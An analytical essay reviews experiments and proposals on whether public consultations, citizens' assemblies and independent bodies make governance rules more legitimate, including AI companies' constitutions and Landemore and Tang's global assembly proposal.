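The account described an exemplary consultation in which tens of thousands of people had commented, staff had carefully analysed the comments, and members of an elected assembly had considered them in their deliberations. It listed ten popular themes, which the researchers took from real comments by other respondents. But it included no claim that the assembly had changed the text in response.

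Only the gain of 0.25 is statistically significant. The same group's rating on the ten-point scale was also 0.56 higher. Hirschl and Hudson conclude that taking part does little to increase support, while the appearance of a fair process can increase it considerably.

Hirschl and Hudson's conclusion about participation is fairly secure when people take part only briefly. Their respondents apparently did not value the chance to speak for its own sake, although Lind and Tyler might have expected them to. Commenting lowered Americans' support by 0.25. Hirschl and Hudson wonder whether cynicism after the 2020 election explains the drop, but they cannot tell.

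Everyone in the five-article experiment, including the control group, could write a comment, and 85% of respondents did. The experiment therefore tested only the effect of adding a vote to commenting. Typing a few lines into a survey is also a much smaller commitment than spending two days in a Lisbon assembly, so the lack of effect in the experiment doesn't contradict the gains in Lisbon.

The mixed result, in which people win on some points and lose on others, may be the most relevant to AI, because real consultations usually end that way, as OpenAI's survey did. People in the mixed group supported the constitution slightly less than the control group, although the difference is only weakly significant. Hirschl and Hudson suggest that the wins make the losses more obvious, a mild form of the frustration effect.

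The evidence that the appearance of fairness increases support is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Only one of the three groups that read the account became more supportive. That result is based on 467 of the 1,299 people who completed the second round, apparently those who spent at least ten minutes on it. Excluding people who rushed is understandable, since a constitution takes time to read. But the account also took time to read, so the ten-minute minimum could have kept different kinds of people in different groups.

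When Hirschl and Hudson analysed each country separately and included everyone who finished, the gain mostly faded. It was 0.18 in the United Kingdom and 0.21 in Canada, neither statistically significant at the usual level, and slightly below zero in the United States and Australia. A rough average of the four, weighted by their precision, is 0.07, with a margin of error that easily includes zero. An account of a fair process may well persuade people who read it attentively, but few members of the public will spend ten minutes reading an AI company's consultation report.

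### Showing losers who disagreed with them

A more recent experiment, *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), tried a richer way of informing people. It studied losers' consent, the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a result as legitimate. The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recruited 181 paid online workers in the United States. Participants voted on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour and the use of race and gender in hiring. The software showed every participant a result in which their side had lost, regardless of how they had voted.

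The experiment independently varied whether participants first gave an AI system a 45-minute spoken interview about their lives and opinions, and whether they used an interactive chart before learning the result. About half did each. The chart showed other interviewees as small figures along a line from opposition to support, based on an AI model's prediction of their views. Participants could click on a figure to see the person's background and hear recordings of them talking about relevant experiences. A supporter of the higher minimum wage could, for instance, hear why someone else opposed it. On average, people opened about four profiles and listened to six minutes of audio.

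| Outcome | Effect of the chart | Effect of the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the decision | +0.71 | No significant effect |
| Understanding of how the decision came about | +0.77 | No significant effect |
| Willingness to abide by it | +0.34 | No significant effect |
| Feeling heard | +0.29 | +0.51 |

Measured in standard deviations, the gains in trust and understanding are large. The gain in willingness to abide by the decision, the closest measure to acceptance, is about half as big and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The chart did not change people's support for the policies. They trusted the decision more while still thinking it was wrong, which is what an organiser hoping for losers' consent would want.

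The interview made people feel heard but did not make them noticeably more willing to accept the decision. This fits Hirschl and Hudson's finding that speaking for oneself does little to increase support. It also suggests that organisers may be wrong to treat participants' feeling of being heard as evidence of legitimacy.

The chart worked best on people who had not given an interview. Its effect on trust was 0.71 for them and about 0.18 for people who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested and so took losing harder. In the constitution experiments, the fair-process account similarly helped people who had only read the draft but not those who had also commented on it. In the German study, the most active contributors ended up less satisfied. None of these results is strong alone, but together they suggest that a good account of the process is less convincing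 to people who put effort into that process and can see what came of it.

The MIT results call for caution for several reasons. The chart combined personal stories with a picture of how opinion was divided, and the experiment can't separate their effects. One participant who used it liked being able to "see how people voted", which is separate from the stories. The comparison was also weak, because people without the chart got only the result and a one-line reason. One of them suspected that "it's rigged". A plain table of votes and a paragraph of explanation might have achieved much of the same gain with far less effort. And no real wage depended on the vote, so participants gave up nothing by accepting defeat.

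### When looking fair may be enough

The participant who suspected rigging was right, because Fulay and colleagues had fixed every result in advance so that each person would lose. The recordings were genuine, but the researchers chose which profiles to show so that the apparent balance of opinion matched the result. This was a sensible way to study losing, but it means the chart raised people's trust in a vote that nobody had counted. Another participant doubted the percentages but felt reassured after hearing their own recording among the profiles.

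Similarly, any rise in support among Hirschl and Hudson's respondents came after they read about careful listening that had no effect on the text. The legal scholar Robert MacCoun, quoted by Esaiasson and colleagues, warned that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation". In *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations*, Jacquet, Ryan and van der Does (2023) describe a long-running complaint that politicians use participation for show. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation on eight levels, the lowest of which were illusions of participation organised by decision-makers.

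A company that publishes a "constitution" for its AI models could be tempted to invite comments, report how many thousands arrived, list the main themes and say that its staff had considered them all. That report could be accurate even if the company never changed a sentence of the constitution. Colombia's science ministry made a similar statement about its AI roadmap, which had barely changed from the draft.

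A fair-process account may work less well for a company than it did in the experiment. Hirschl and Hudson told respondents that an elected assembly was writing the constitution and that the public would vote on it in a binding referendum. An AI company can usually offer neither. The account also failed in the five-article experiment, where the changes were short and plain. It worked only with a long text and hundreds of small revisions, which made it hard to check what the drafters had done. Most users won't compare two versions of a company's rules, but journalists and researchers can, and can tell everyone else what changed.

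In separate research on how politicians respond to the public, Esaiasson and his co-authors found that listening and explaining increased acceptance more than following majority opinion did. This held provided that people believed the politicians had paid attention, which those who disliked the decision found hard to believe.

Most people will never take part in a company's consultation, so any gain in legitimacy depends on what they learn about it. An honest company could apply this lesson from the same experiments by publishing the comments, marking each change and explaining each refusal, so that sceptics can check its account. It is unknown whether this would keep people's support for longer than a flattering summary would. Neither Hirschl and Hudson nor Fulay and colleagues report what people thought of the process once they learned that their input had changed nothing.

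## Whether prior distrust strengthens or weakens the effect

Most experiments on unwelcome decisions report how much a better process helps on average. That average isn't much use to a convener whom many people distrust, because it could come from a consultation that reassures the most suspicious people or from one that pleases only those who already trusted the convener. In either case, prior trust would be a moderator, a factor that changes the size or direction of another factor's effect. Psychologists have given good reasons to expect each result.

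### Two predictions

People subject to an authority's decisions want to know whether it will treat them well, but they usually can't find out directly. Kees van den Bos, Henk Wilke and Allan Lind argued in *When Do We Need Procedural Fairness?* (1998) that people instead judge the authority by whether they got a fair hearing, which they can see. If this is right, participation may compensate for a lack of trust, and a consultation should matter most to people who have no other grounds for confidence.

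The evidence supports only a narrower version of this idea. Fair procedures influenced people who had no information about whether the authority was trustworthy, but not people who did. Citizens who feel sure they know what their government is like belong in the second group, even if everything they know is bad. Fair procedures may therefore compensate for a lack of trust better when the authority is a new regulator, or an AI company that people have barely heard of, than when it is a government that has disappointed them for decades.

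De Cremer and Tyler (2007) predicted the opposite in *The effects of trust in authority and procedural fairness on cooperation*. They assumed that fair procedures matter less when people distrust the authority using them, because people can easily dismiss a hearing as a show. In two experiments and two field studies, fair procedures made people more willing to cooperate with an authority mainly when they already trusted it.

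The effect also depends on whether people get the outcome they want. In three studies published in 2015, Bianchi, Brockner and Van den Bos found that people who trusted a decision-maker reacted especially badly when both the process and the outcome were poor, while people who distrusted the decision-maker reacted especially well when both were good. Brockner, Bianchi and Van den Bos found the same pattern in five studies of employees' trust in management. They suggest that people react to surprises. A distrustful employee expects bad treatment, and a fair hearing followed by bad news isn't different enough from that to change their mind. A fair process should therefore do less to reconcile distrustful people to rules they dislike than it does for trusting people.

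Being heard can also matter more to people who are suspicious. In one of two experiments in *How do people react to negative procedures* (2005), some participants learned that the experimenter was biased in favour of another participant. The bias made them react more negatively only if they had no chance to give their opinion. Being heard seems to have offset the effect of the apparent bias, which gives the compensation view some support.

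### The disagreement as an equation

Let P be 1 if the public took part in a decision and 0 if it did not, and let T be a person's trust in the authority on a scale from 0 to 10. A simple model of how willing that person is to accept the decision is:

acceptance = a + bP + cT + dPT

Here a is the acceptance of someone with no trust when nobody consulted the public, and c is how much acceptance then rises with each point of trust. The effect of participation is acceptance with it (a + b + cT + dT) minus acceptance without it (a + cT), which equals b + dT. If d is negative, participation helps distrustful people most, as the compensation view predicts, whereas a positive d means participation works better the more trust people have.

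Some invented numbers make the difference easier to see:

| Prediction | b | d | Effect at T = 2 | Effect at T = 5 | Effect at T = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation compensates for distrust | 1.2 | −0.12 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Participation needs trust | 0 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The two predictions are almost the same in the middle of the scale, so readers could hardly distinguish them using a study that reports only an average. For someone at T = 2, however, the first predicted effect is nearly five times as large as the second.

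Participation can compensate for distrust and still leave distrustful people less accepting than trusting people. Suppose c is 0.4. Without participation, a trusting person at T = 8 scores 2.4 points higher than a distrustful person at T = 2. With the compensating kind of participation, the trusting person still scores 1.68 points higher.

Researchers can randomly assign people to read about a consultation, but not to trust the government. An estimate of d therefore shows which people respond more, not what would happen if their trust changed. Distrustful people may differ from others in income, education or political views, and any of these could explain their response.

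### An Irish experiment in which everyone lost

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up*, tested how citizens' assemblies affect people who don't take part in them. In a scenario experiment, they randomly gave 1,309 Irish adults different descriptions of a decision and asked them to judge it. The respondents were recruited online in the winter of 2020–21.

Respondents first read about a plan to pay every adult €200 a week and every child a smaller amount. The payments would replace most other welfare benefits, and higher taxes would fund them. After saying whether they were for or against the plan, respondents read an account of how Ireland had decided on it, in which the decision was always the opposite of what they wanted.

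The account came in six versions (a 3 × 2 design). In a third of them no assembly had met, in a third an assembly had recommended what the respondent wanted, and in a third it had recommended the opposite. Parliament made the final decision in half of the versions, and voters made it in a referendum in the other half. Respondents then answered three questions about how fair the process was and two about how willing they were to accept the decision. The researchers turned the answers into two scores from 0 to 10.

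| Feature of the process | Change in perceived fairness | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly met (average) | +0.70 | +0.36 |
| It opposed the respondent, and the final decision followed its advice | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| It agreed with the respondent, and the final decision went against its advice | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Voters decided instead of parliament | +1.47 | +1.15 |

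As in the Swedish experiments, acceptance rose less than perceived fairness, in this case about half as much. A referendum raised acceptance about three times as much as an assembly did. Losers scored roughly 5.6 on acceptance when parliament decided alone, 6.0 when an assembly met first and 6.7 when voters decided without an assembly. Germann and colleagues suggest that people may see a process as fairer when it gives everyone a voice, rather than only a few people chosen by lot. Referendums are hard to use for AI rules, because a company can't call a national one and few governments would hold one on what a chatbot may say.

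The two middle rows appear to show that an assembly works better when the authorities take its advice. That may be true, but in this design, an assembly whose advice prevailed had also disagreed with the respondent. Learning that a group of ordinary people had studied the plan and reached the opposite conclusion could make losing easier to accept, whether or not respondents thought better of parliament for listening. The effect did not come from changing respondents' minds about the plan, since those in all six groups were equally likely to change their minds.

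Before the experiment, respondents rated their trust in politicians from 0 to 10. Germann and colleagues classed scores of 0 to 5 as low trust and 6 or more as high trust, then analyzed each group separately. In the low-trust group, assemblies had a large effect on perceived fairness and acceptance, and so did whether the final decision followed the assembly's advice. In the high-trust group, assemblies had no effect on either outcome, even when the decision followed their advice. Referendums also had a larger effect in the low-trust group, but they had a small positive effect in the high-trust group too.

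This is good evidence for compensation, but splitting a sample in two is a crude way to estimate d. It groups people who answered 5 with those who answered 0 rather than with those who answered 6. The researchers also warn that the estimates are less precise because each group is smaller than the full sample. And finding a significant effect in only one group doesn't prove that the effects differ. Effects of 0.6 and 0.3, each with a margin of error of 0.5, would produce the same pattern, but the difference between them could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that assemblies helped distrustful people, and that their effect on trusting people was too small for this study to detect.

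The pattern held when the researchers moved the dividing line up or down by a point. They had predicted it, which makes a fluke less likely. But they had also predicted that assemblies would matter more to people who thought the issue was important and to people with strong opinions, and neither prediction came true.

After the story, 22% of respondents could not correctly recall whether an assembly had taken part, and 40% could not recall the final decision. The average effects were similar among those who remembered everything, but the researchers did not repeat the comparison by level of trust in that smaller group.

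### The same pattern in South Korea

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) estimated d more directly in a larger experiment, reported in *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making*. In March 2023 they asked 2,083 South Korean adults about two invented local decisions, one to spend more on building a public park and one to merge schools that were losing pupils. Both kinds of decision often cause disputes in Korea. Respondents first said how much they supported each policy, then read that the local authorities had adopted it either after consulting a citizens' forum or without public participation.

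Respondents rated each process on five-point scales for how legitimate, fair and appropriate it was, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. The forum raised this score for both policies, among opponents as well as supporters.

The researchers measured hostility to political elites with four statements, such as "Elected officials talk a lot but do not take action", and fitted an equation like the one above with this measure in place of trust. The forum's effect grew with hostility to elites, as would be expected under compensation. The effect was clearly positive from the middle of the scale upwards and undetectable below it. However, fewer than 3% of respondents had a favourable view of elites, so the estimate for them rests on about 60 people at most. When the researchers used trust in political institutions instead, the effect was again larger among people with less trust.

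One of the four statements, "I want to be represented by the people, rather than politicians," comes close to measuring support for citizens' forums, because anyone who agrees with it will prefer a process that involves the people. Kim and colleagues therefore tested each statement separately. The wording of that statement does not fully explain the result, because the forum's effect increased with agreement on all four statements for the park and on three of them for the school merger.

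A bigger worry is that the control group read that the authorities had decided without public participation, which draws attention to the exclusion. People who already resent politicians may have rated that process lower as a result, and the gap would then partly reflect anger at being shut out. The experiments with a biased experimenter fit this reading, since suspicion did harm only when people had no voice. Kim and colleagues found no sign that respondents were adjusting their answers to please the researchers, but that is a separate problem. If distrustful people mainly punish exclusion, a government loses a good deal of legitimacy by consulting nobody but may gain little by improving a consultation that is already adequate.

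The Korean experiment also measured perceived legitimacy, not acceptance, and the decisions affected other people's towns. Going by the Irish results, the effect on acceptance would probably be smaller.

### Why these results differ from the psychological studies

Both scenario experiments suggest that prior distrust strengthens the effect, while De Cremer and Tyler's four studies suggest that distrust weakens it. The Irish result also conflicts with the pattern that Bianchi and colleagues found, because every Irish respondent received an unfavourable outcome and a better process still had a larger effect on the distrustful ones.

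The most likely explanation is that the processes involved different people. De Cremer and Tyler studied how people respond to fair procedures used by the same authority they trust or distrust. Irish respondents rated their trust in politicians, but ordinary citizens sat in the assembly. Germann and colleagues expected distrustful people to welcome the assembly because it bypasses politicians. Someone who distrusts politicians can trust an assembly without changing their opinion of politicians.

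If that is right, the effect of distrust depends on who controls the consultation. OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec resembles a hearing before a distrusted authority, because the company controlled the whole process and people who distrust OpenAI had nobody else in it to trust. The assembly in Snohomish County is closer to the Irish scenario, because a nonprofit ran it and the members wrote their own recommendations. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of process among people who distrust an AI company, so this is still a guess, but it could be tested.

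Scenario experiments also make a process unusually easy to believe in. The Irish respondents read, as a fact of the story, that randomly selected citizens had heard from experts and deliberated at length. A distrustful person who read the same thing on a government website might not believe it. According to the trust-first view, such doubts are how distrust undermines a fair process, and these experiments leave little room for them. The experiments therefore probably overstate the effect a real assembly would have on people who distrust whoever announces it.

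### Do distrustful people like assemblies more?

Surveys of support for mini-publics don't settle whether prior distrust strengthens or weakens the effect. Even if distrustful people were the keenest on assemblies, that would not show that assemblies reassure them, because a person's opinion of assemblies in general is separate from the effect of one assembly on their judgement of a decision. The surveys also give conflicting results about who likes assemblies.

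*Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (Pilet, Bol and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of people in 15 Western European countries in spring 2020. Respondents were asked to rate, from 0 to 10, whether it was a good idea to let citizens selected by lot (sortition) make decisions "instead of politicians". The average answer was 4.3, and 18% chose 0. Support was higher among people with less education, people who found politics too complicated and, above all, people with a poor opinion of political elites. It was 0.66 points lower for each step towards a favourable opinion of elites on a scale from 1 to 4. Yet people who were dissatisfied with how democracy works in their country were no more supportive than others, so the result depends on which kind of discontent researchers measure.

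Pilet and colleagues also tested whether people like assemblies for their own sake or because they expect to win. They told a random half of respondents what share of their compatriots agreed with them about European integration, immigration and social benefits. An assembly chosen by lot should roughly mirror the public, so people who learn they are in the majority can expect it to take their side. On Europe and immigration, support for assemblies rose with the share who agreed.

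The effect was modest. According to the published estimates, learning that 70% rather than 30% of the country agrees with you raises support by about 0.2 points on Europe and 0.3 on immigration. On social benefits, people in the majority were more supportive whether or not they saw the figures, perhaps because they could already guess what others thought. Self-interest explains part of the support, but other motives may also matter. The estimates suggest that some supporters would become less enthusiastic if an assembly recommended something they disliked.

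The phrase "instead of politicians" may have attracted people who simply wanted politicians to lose power. Almost all real assemblies only give advice, as van Dijk, Werner and Marien (2024) point out in *The perceived problem-solving potential of deliberative minipublics*. In a survey, they described a forum that makes recommendations and asked 1,579 Belgians whether they favoured using such forums on important topics. Satisfied and dissatisfied people supported the idea about equally.

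Respondents rated Belgian politics on five points, such as whether politicians listen to citizens and whether competent people make the decisions, and then rated how citizens' forums would do on the same points. Dissatisfied people expected forums to be a clear improvement, while highly satisfied people expected them to change little. This fits the Irish result fairly well. Trusting people may see an assembly as a pleasant extra and judge the decision as they would have without it.

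Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024), in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, found slightly less support for mini-publics among people who distrust government and parliament. About 2,000 people in each of the United States, Ireland and Finland rated how appropriate mini-publics are as a way to involve citizens, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with low trust gave an average of 4.71, compared with 5.06 for those with high trust. Trust in fellow citizens made much more difference. The average was 5.56 among people who trusted ordinary citizens to make political decisions, compared with 4.31 among those who did not.

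In a conjoint experiment, the same respondents repeatedly chose between two imaginary forums whose features varied at random. On the whole, they preferred forums that advise politicians over ones that make binding decisions, and forums that include politicians over ones made up only of citizens. Distrustful people were more open than trusting people to keeping politicians out, but even they did not favour binding decisions, which suggests that they want to check politicians more than replace them.

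The equation shows how distrustful people can like assemblies less and still gain more from them. In the compensating example with c at 0.4, the person at T = 2 has an acceptance score 1.68 points lower with participation than the person at T = 8, so a survey of people's opinions of participatory decisions would find more approval among the trusting. But participation raised the distrustful person's score by 0.96 and the trusting person's by only 0.24. A convener who wants to build legitimacy should care about that increase, which an experiment with a control group measures and a survey of support does not.

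### Why distrustful Irish people do not stand in for a low-trust society

Patterns among individuals don't always hold between countries, as the OECD's figures on AI showed. Even if assemblies work on distrustful people in Ireland, they may not work better in a country where most people are distrustful. In Goldberg and colleagues' surveys of three countries, the pattern reversed. Within each country, people with more political trust were slightly more favourable to mini-publics, but Finland, which has the most political trust of the three, was the least favourable, with an average of 4.47 compared with about 5.05 in both Ireland and the United States.

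To put the problem in terms of the equation, suppose that the effect of participation depends on a person's own trust, T, and also on the average trust in their country, M:

effect of participation = b₀ + dT + gM

M is the same for everyone in an Irish experiment, so gM becomes part of b, and researchers cannot estimate g from Irish data alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that d is −0.12, b₀ is 0.2 and g is 0.2. If Ireland's average trust is 5, a distrustful person at T = 2 gains 0.96 from participation, as in the earlier example. In a country where average trust is 2, an equally distrustful person gains only 0.36. Participation can therefore help distrustful people most within every country and still work worst in the most distrustful countries.

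There are good reasons to think g is positive. Somebody has to run the lottery, choose the experts, publish the recommendations and report on them. A distrustful Irish person may think little of politicians but still believe a judge or a broadcaster would notice if the lottery were fixed. Such reassurance is much harder to find in Peru, where few people trust the courts or the police either. If people in a low-trust society also think poorly of one another's judgement, an assembly loses the advantage that mattered most in Goldberg and colleagues' surveys.

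Irish assemblies also have a record that few others can match. By the time of the experiment, they had helped to bring about same-sex marriage and legal abortion, and about two thirds of Irish voters had heard of the assembly that discussed abortion. Germann and colleagues chose Ireland because people respond more realistically to a scenario when they know what it describes. The choice was sensible, but it means that their distrustful respondents had seen assemblies lead to changes in the law. In a country where consultations usually come to nothing, distrustful people would judge the same scenario from a different experience.

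On the other hand, g could be negative. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that demand for letting ordinary citizens make some decisions might be stronger in the Global South, where representative institutions have often failed people. They studied only wealthy, established democracies, and they call for research in the Global South.

The South Korean evidence comes from outside the West, but South Korea is only partly a low-trust society. Koreans trust their parliament less than people in Indonesia, Japan, Mongolia or Taiwan trust theirs, and hostility to elites is widespread. But Korea has held eight consecutive presidential elections since 1987, and power has changed hands peacefully. Most Koreans also trusted their national government in the OECD's 2025 survey, though that was after a change of president. Kim and colleagues cite studies from Indonesia, Afghanistan and Honduras that found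 similar benefits where institutions were much weaker, but these mostly concerned local development projects, where people can see for themselves whether the work gets done.

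## Who convenes the process: governments, companies and independent bodies

In the Irish experiment, people who distrusted politicians may have welcomed the assembly because it had no politicians in it. But even an assembly without politicians needs someone to choose the question, send the invitations and pay for the venue. People who receive an invitation often know little about the process except who sent it, so they judge it by what they think of the sender.

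### What people can infer from an invitation

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that her government would really use the public's advice on AI. Suppose too that governments that mean to listen hold a consultation 80% of the time, and that governments that don't still hold one 60% of the time, because consulting people is cheap and looks good. These numbers are invented, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the confidence she should have once the invitation arrives:

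(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.25

Her confidence has risen by only five points. In a country where insincere governments hold consultations 90% of the time, the same formula gives 18%, so the invitation would make her slightly more suspicious.

A convener can earn more trust by making a commitment that an insincere one would avoid, such as accepting a legal duty to answer each recommendation in public. If only 10% of insincere governments would accept that duty, the citizen's confidence that the government is sincere rises to 67%. Few people reason this precisely, but the example shows why the same invitation can reassure people in one country and annoy them in another.

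### Hungary's national consultations

Batory and Svensson note in *How not to conduct a consultation* that the academic literature treats public participation, with some exaggeration, as "a panacea to all ills in Western democracies", including declining trust in government. But governments can also hold consultations for purposes other than seeking the public's views, and Hungary is the standard European example.

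Under Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian government repeatedly mailed questionnaires to adults and called them national consultations. The 2015 questionnaire, on immigration and terrorism, went to about eight million people with a covering letter from Orbán. One question was whether people agreed with the government that Hungary should support families and future children instead of immigration. In 2017 the government sent out a list of policies it attributed to the financier George Soros and asked people whether they supported each one. It advertised the consultation on billboards as part of a long campaign against him.

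The government wrote the questions, counted the replies and announced the results, with no independent check. It then cited the replies as public backing for policies it had already chosen. About a million people answered in 2015, and the government reported over two million replies in 2017. These are very large numbers for a consultation, but they are weak evidence of public opinion because people who objected to the questions had good reason not to reply.

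A questionnaire like this may still please the government's supporters, who see a large majority confirm their views, but it makes later invitations harder for everyone else to believe. If a Hungarian ministry wanted honest advice on AI rules, it would have to send people something that looked clearly different from what they had received before, and an outside body would probably have to write the questions and count the answers.

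### Consultation in China

The Chinese government doesn't need to win competitive elections, but it invites comments on draft laws. *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits* (Truex 2017) tested how this affects people's opinion of the government by showing a random group of Chinese internet users the online portals where the National People's Congress, the national legislature, collects comments. Among less educated users who were shut out of politics, seeing the portals increased satisfaction with the regime and made the government seem more responsive. It had no such effect on better educated and better connected users, perhaps because they had a clearer idea of how little the comments would change.

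This is some of the best evidence on when people recognise that a consultation is being managed. It fits van den Bos and colleagues' finding that fair procedures influence people who have no other information about an authority. It also suggests that a government could raise its average approval with a portal while failing to persuade the people most able to criticise it.

In another experiment in China, Thomas Bernauer and colleagues (2016) found that involving civil society made people more supportive of climate policy-making. Environmental groups give people someone other than the government to trust, as the assembly may have done in Ireland. But climate policy is a relatively safe subject in China, and the government decides which groups may operate, so the result may not extend to rules on what an AI system can say about politics.

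A third study, described in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), separated legal form from participation. Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021) tested "pure" legality, in which the government acts through law but does not guarantee rights or have independent courts. Legality alone raised perceived legitimacy among Chinese respondents, even for online censorship. Signs of procedural fairness, such as voice and respectful treatment, raised it more.

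Many Chinese respondents overstate their trust in the government, but random assignment helps correct for this. If people in both groups overstate their approval by ten points, the error cancels when researchers subtract one average from the other. It doesn't cancel if reading about a government consultation reminds people that the government may be watching, because the group that read about it would then exaggerate more. Truex's result is hard to explain this way unless the reminder affected mainly less educated people.

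### Can a company's own consultation legitimise its power?

Abiri, a legal scholar, argues that better procedures can't establish why a company should have power in the first place. Publishing rules, explaining decisions and allowing appeals may persuade users that the company exercises its power carefully. But as Abiri notes, citing the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, corporate authority doesn't come from the consent of the people subject to it.

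Abiri's main example is the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The board works much like a court, in that it has a charter, issues reasoned opinions and aims to set precedents. Abiri accepts that such bodies can make decisions less arbitrary, but he thinks they can legitimise only how a company moderates speech. He also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which a company consults people for show without giving them a real say.

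Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's public forums and is now at IBM, views the same board more favorably. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), he calls it a "vital proof of concept" for independent bodies that settle questions companies struggle with. He wants both companies and governments to consult the public regularly, and suggests that a "People's Constitutional AI Council" could eventually oversee AI systems as well as advise on them.

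Rose and Abiri could both be right about the board, because Rose asks whether an independent body can decide hard cases well and Abiri asks who gave it the right to. A company could likewise learn a lot from a consultation, and write better rules as a result, without persuading anyone that it should be writing them. Participants in Meta's forum on AI glasses seem to have made this distinction, since most valued the event and few wanted companies to set the rules.

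Still, Abiri defines legitimacy as what people believe, so whether a company can gain it is an empirical question. The Chinese study complicates his argument, because if legal form makes censorship more acceptable even when the public has no part in writing the rules, then published rules and an appeals process might do the same for an AI company. Abiri acknowledges that legal form can quickly increase acceptance, but he expects the gain to be fragile, especially in democracies, where people want a part in writing the rules, explanations and a way to object. That is plausible, but he has no study that tracks people's opinions of a company's rules over time.

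### Experts, juries and contractors

Content moderation offers an older and more direct test of who should decide. In a 2022 experiment, *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Christina Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users moderation decisions, each randomly attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Respondents saw expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although the researchers had reason to expect juries to do best because they are independent and represent ordinary people. Whether respondents agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it, as in the Swedish experiments on public policy.

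This result is discouraging for a company that hopes to gain legitimacy by letting its users make decisions. It also agrees with a survey that Rose cites, in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to deal with AI guardrails. But moderators apply rules to single posts, which people may well see as a technical job. They might prefer experts for that job and still want the public to help decide the rules. All four kinds of moderator also worked within Facebook's system, so the experiment couldn't measure how much Facebook's own reputation mattered.

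### The case for starting with the companies anyway

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that the heads of AI companies should hold a worldwide consultation soon. She reasons that if AI may transform society within a few years, there isn't time to organise assemblies in every country first, and that only the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI already have two-way contact with around a billion people each.

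She proposes three stages:

1. AI models would ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never do, then help to draft a statement that most people could accept. This could take months.
2. People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national assemblies, and referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the result.

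Landemore concedes that the first draft would have "limited legitimacy". She argues in its defence that most early democratic constitutions excluded women altogether, and later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. On this view, an imperfect start is better than waiting, provided a fuller process follows.

The comparison is fair to a point, but people excluded from those constitutions could eventually win a vote and change them, while dissatisfied ChatGPT users cannot amend a document that OpenAI controls, however many of them there are. Landemore recognises this danger. She wants governments to provide official standing, public funding and a commitment to act on the results, and she wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that a process started by companies "does not end as one owned by them". Her plan therefore depends on reaching the third stage, for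 which the companies' cooperation is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Her examples give reasons to doubt that companies would get beyond the first. She advised OpenAI on Democratic Inputs to AI in 2023 and writes that the program never came close to what the company's reach could support. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in a single week in 2025. Yet in January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude that a small internal team had written, with input from the model and a few outside experts. These companies are plainly able to ask people questions, but so far they have shown much less interest in giving the answers any authority.

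Anthropic's interviews have the same selection problem as Meta's forums, and no number of respondents would fix it, because people who avoid Claude out of distrust of Anthropic will never be interviewed.

Imperfect public input is easier to defend as a way to improve rules than as a source of legitimacy. A company that consults nobody will still write rules for its models, so even a biased survey may help it avoid some mistakes. That is a good reason to consult people, as long as the company doesn't present the result as public consent.

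Abiri proposes instead that a public body adopt the rules for an important AI system, publish its reasons and revise the rules through public procedures. He calls this public constitutional AI. Legislatures or agencies could do this for systems that governments use, and industry codes supervised by regulators could cover private systems. He would allow mini-publics a part if they were credibly representative and the adopting institution had to follow their advice or justify departing from it.

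He advises countries to use institutions that the public already recognises as authoritative. This works well for Norway, but Peru has no obvious candidate. Moving AI rules from a distrusted company to a distrusted ministry would formally increase accountability, but it might not change how the public sees the rules.

### A global assembly independent of both

In September 2026, Landemore published a second proposal, this time with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for slower progress in frontier AI, the most capable systems. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues that the companies can't simply agree to slow down, because each fears that its rivals will carry on. The American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other.

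Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a situation in game theory where everyone does best by cooperating but cooperates only if they expect others to. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to a company, racing on is worth 3 whatever anyone else does, and slowing down while a rival races is worth 0. If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average. It should slow down only if 4p is greater than 3, which means it must be more than 75% sure of its rival. (The numbers are again invented.)

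In Landemore and Tang's account, nobody has to be forced to cooperate, but everyone needs assurance that the others are cooperating. That requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-like access to their systems, but Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators engaged by the companies, using risk thresholds the companies define, can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

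Independence would remove the most obvious reason for suspicion, and the Irish results suggest that distrustful people respond well to an assembly of ordinary citizens. But while the Irish assembly had to reassure voters who had lost an argument, this one would also have to reassure companies and governments that suspect one another of cheating. Randomly chosen people can judge how much risk is acceptable, but they can't tell whether a company is secretly training a more powerful model. They would have to depend on technical inspectors, which would revive the dispute about who appoints them.

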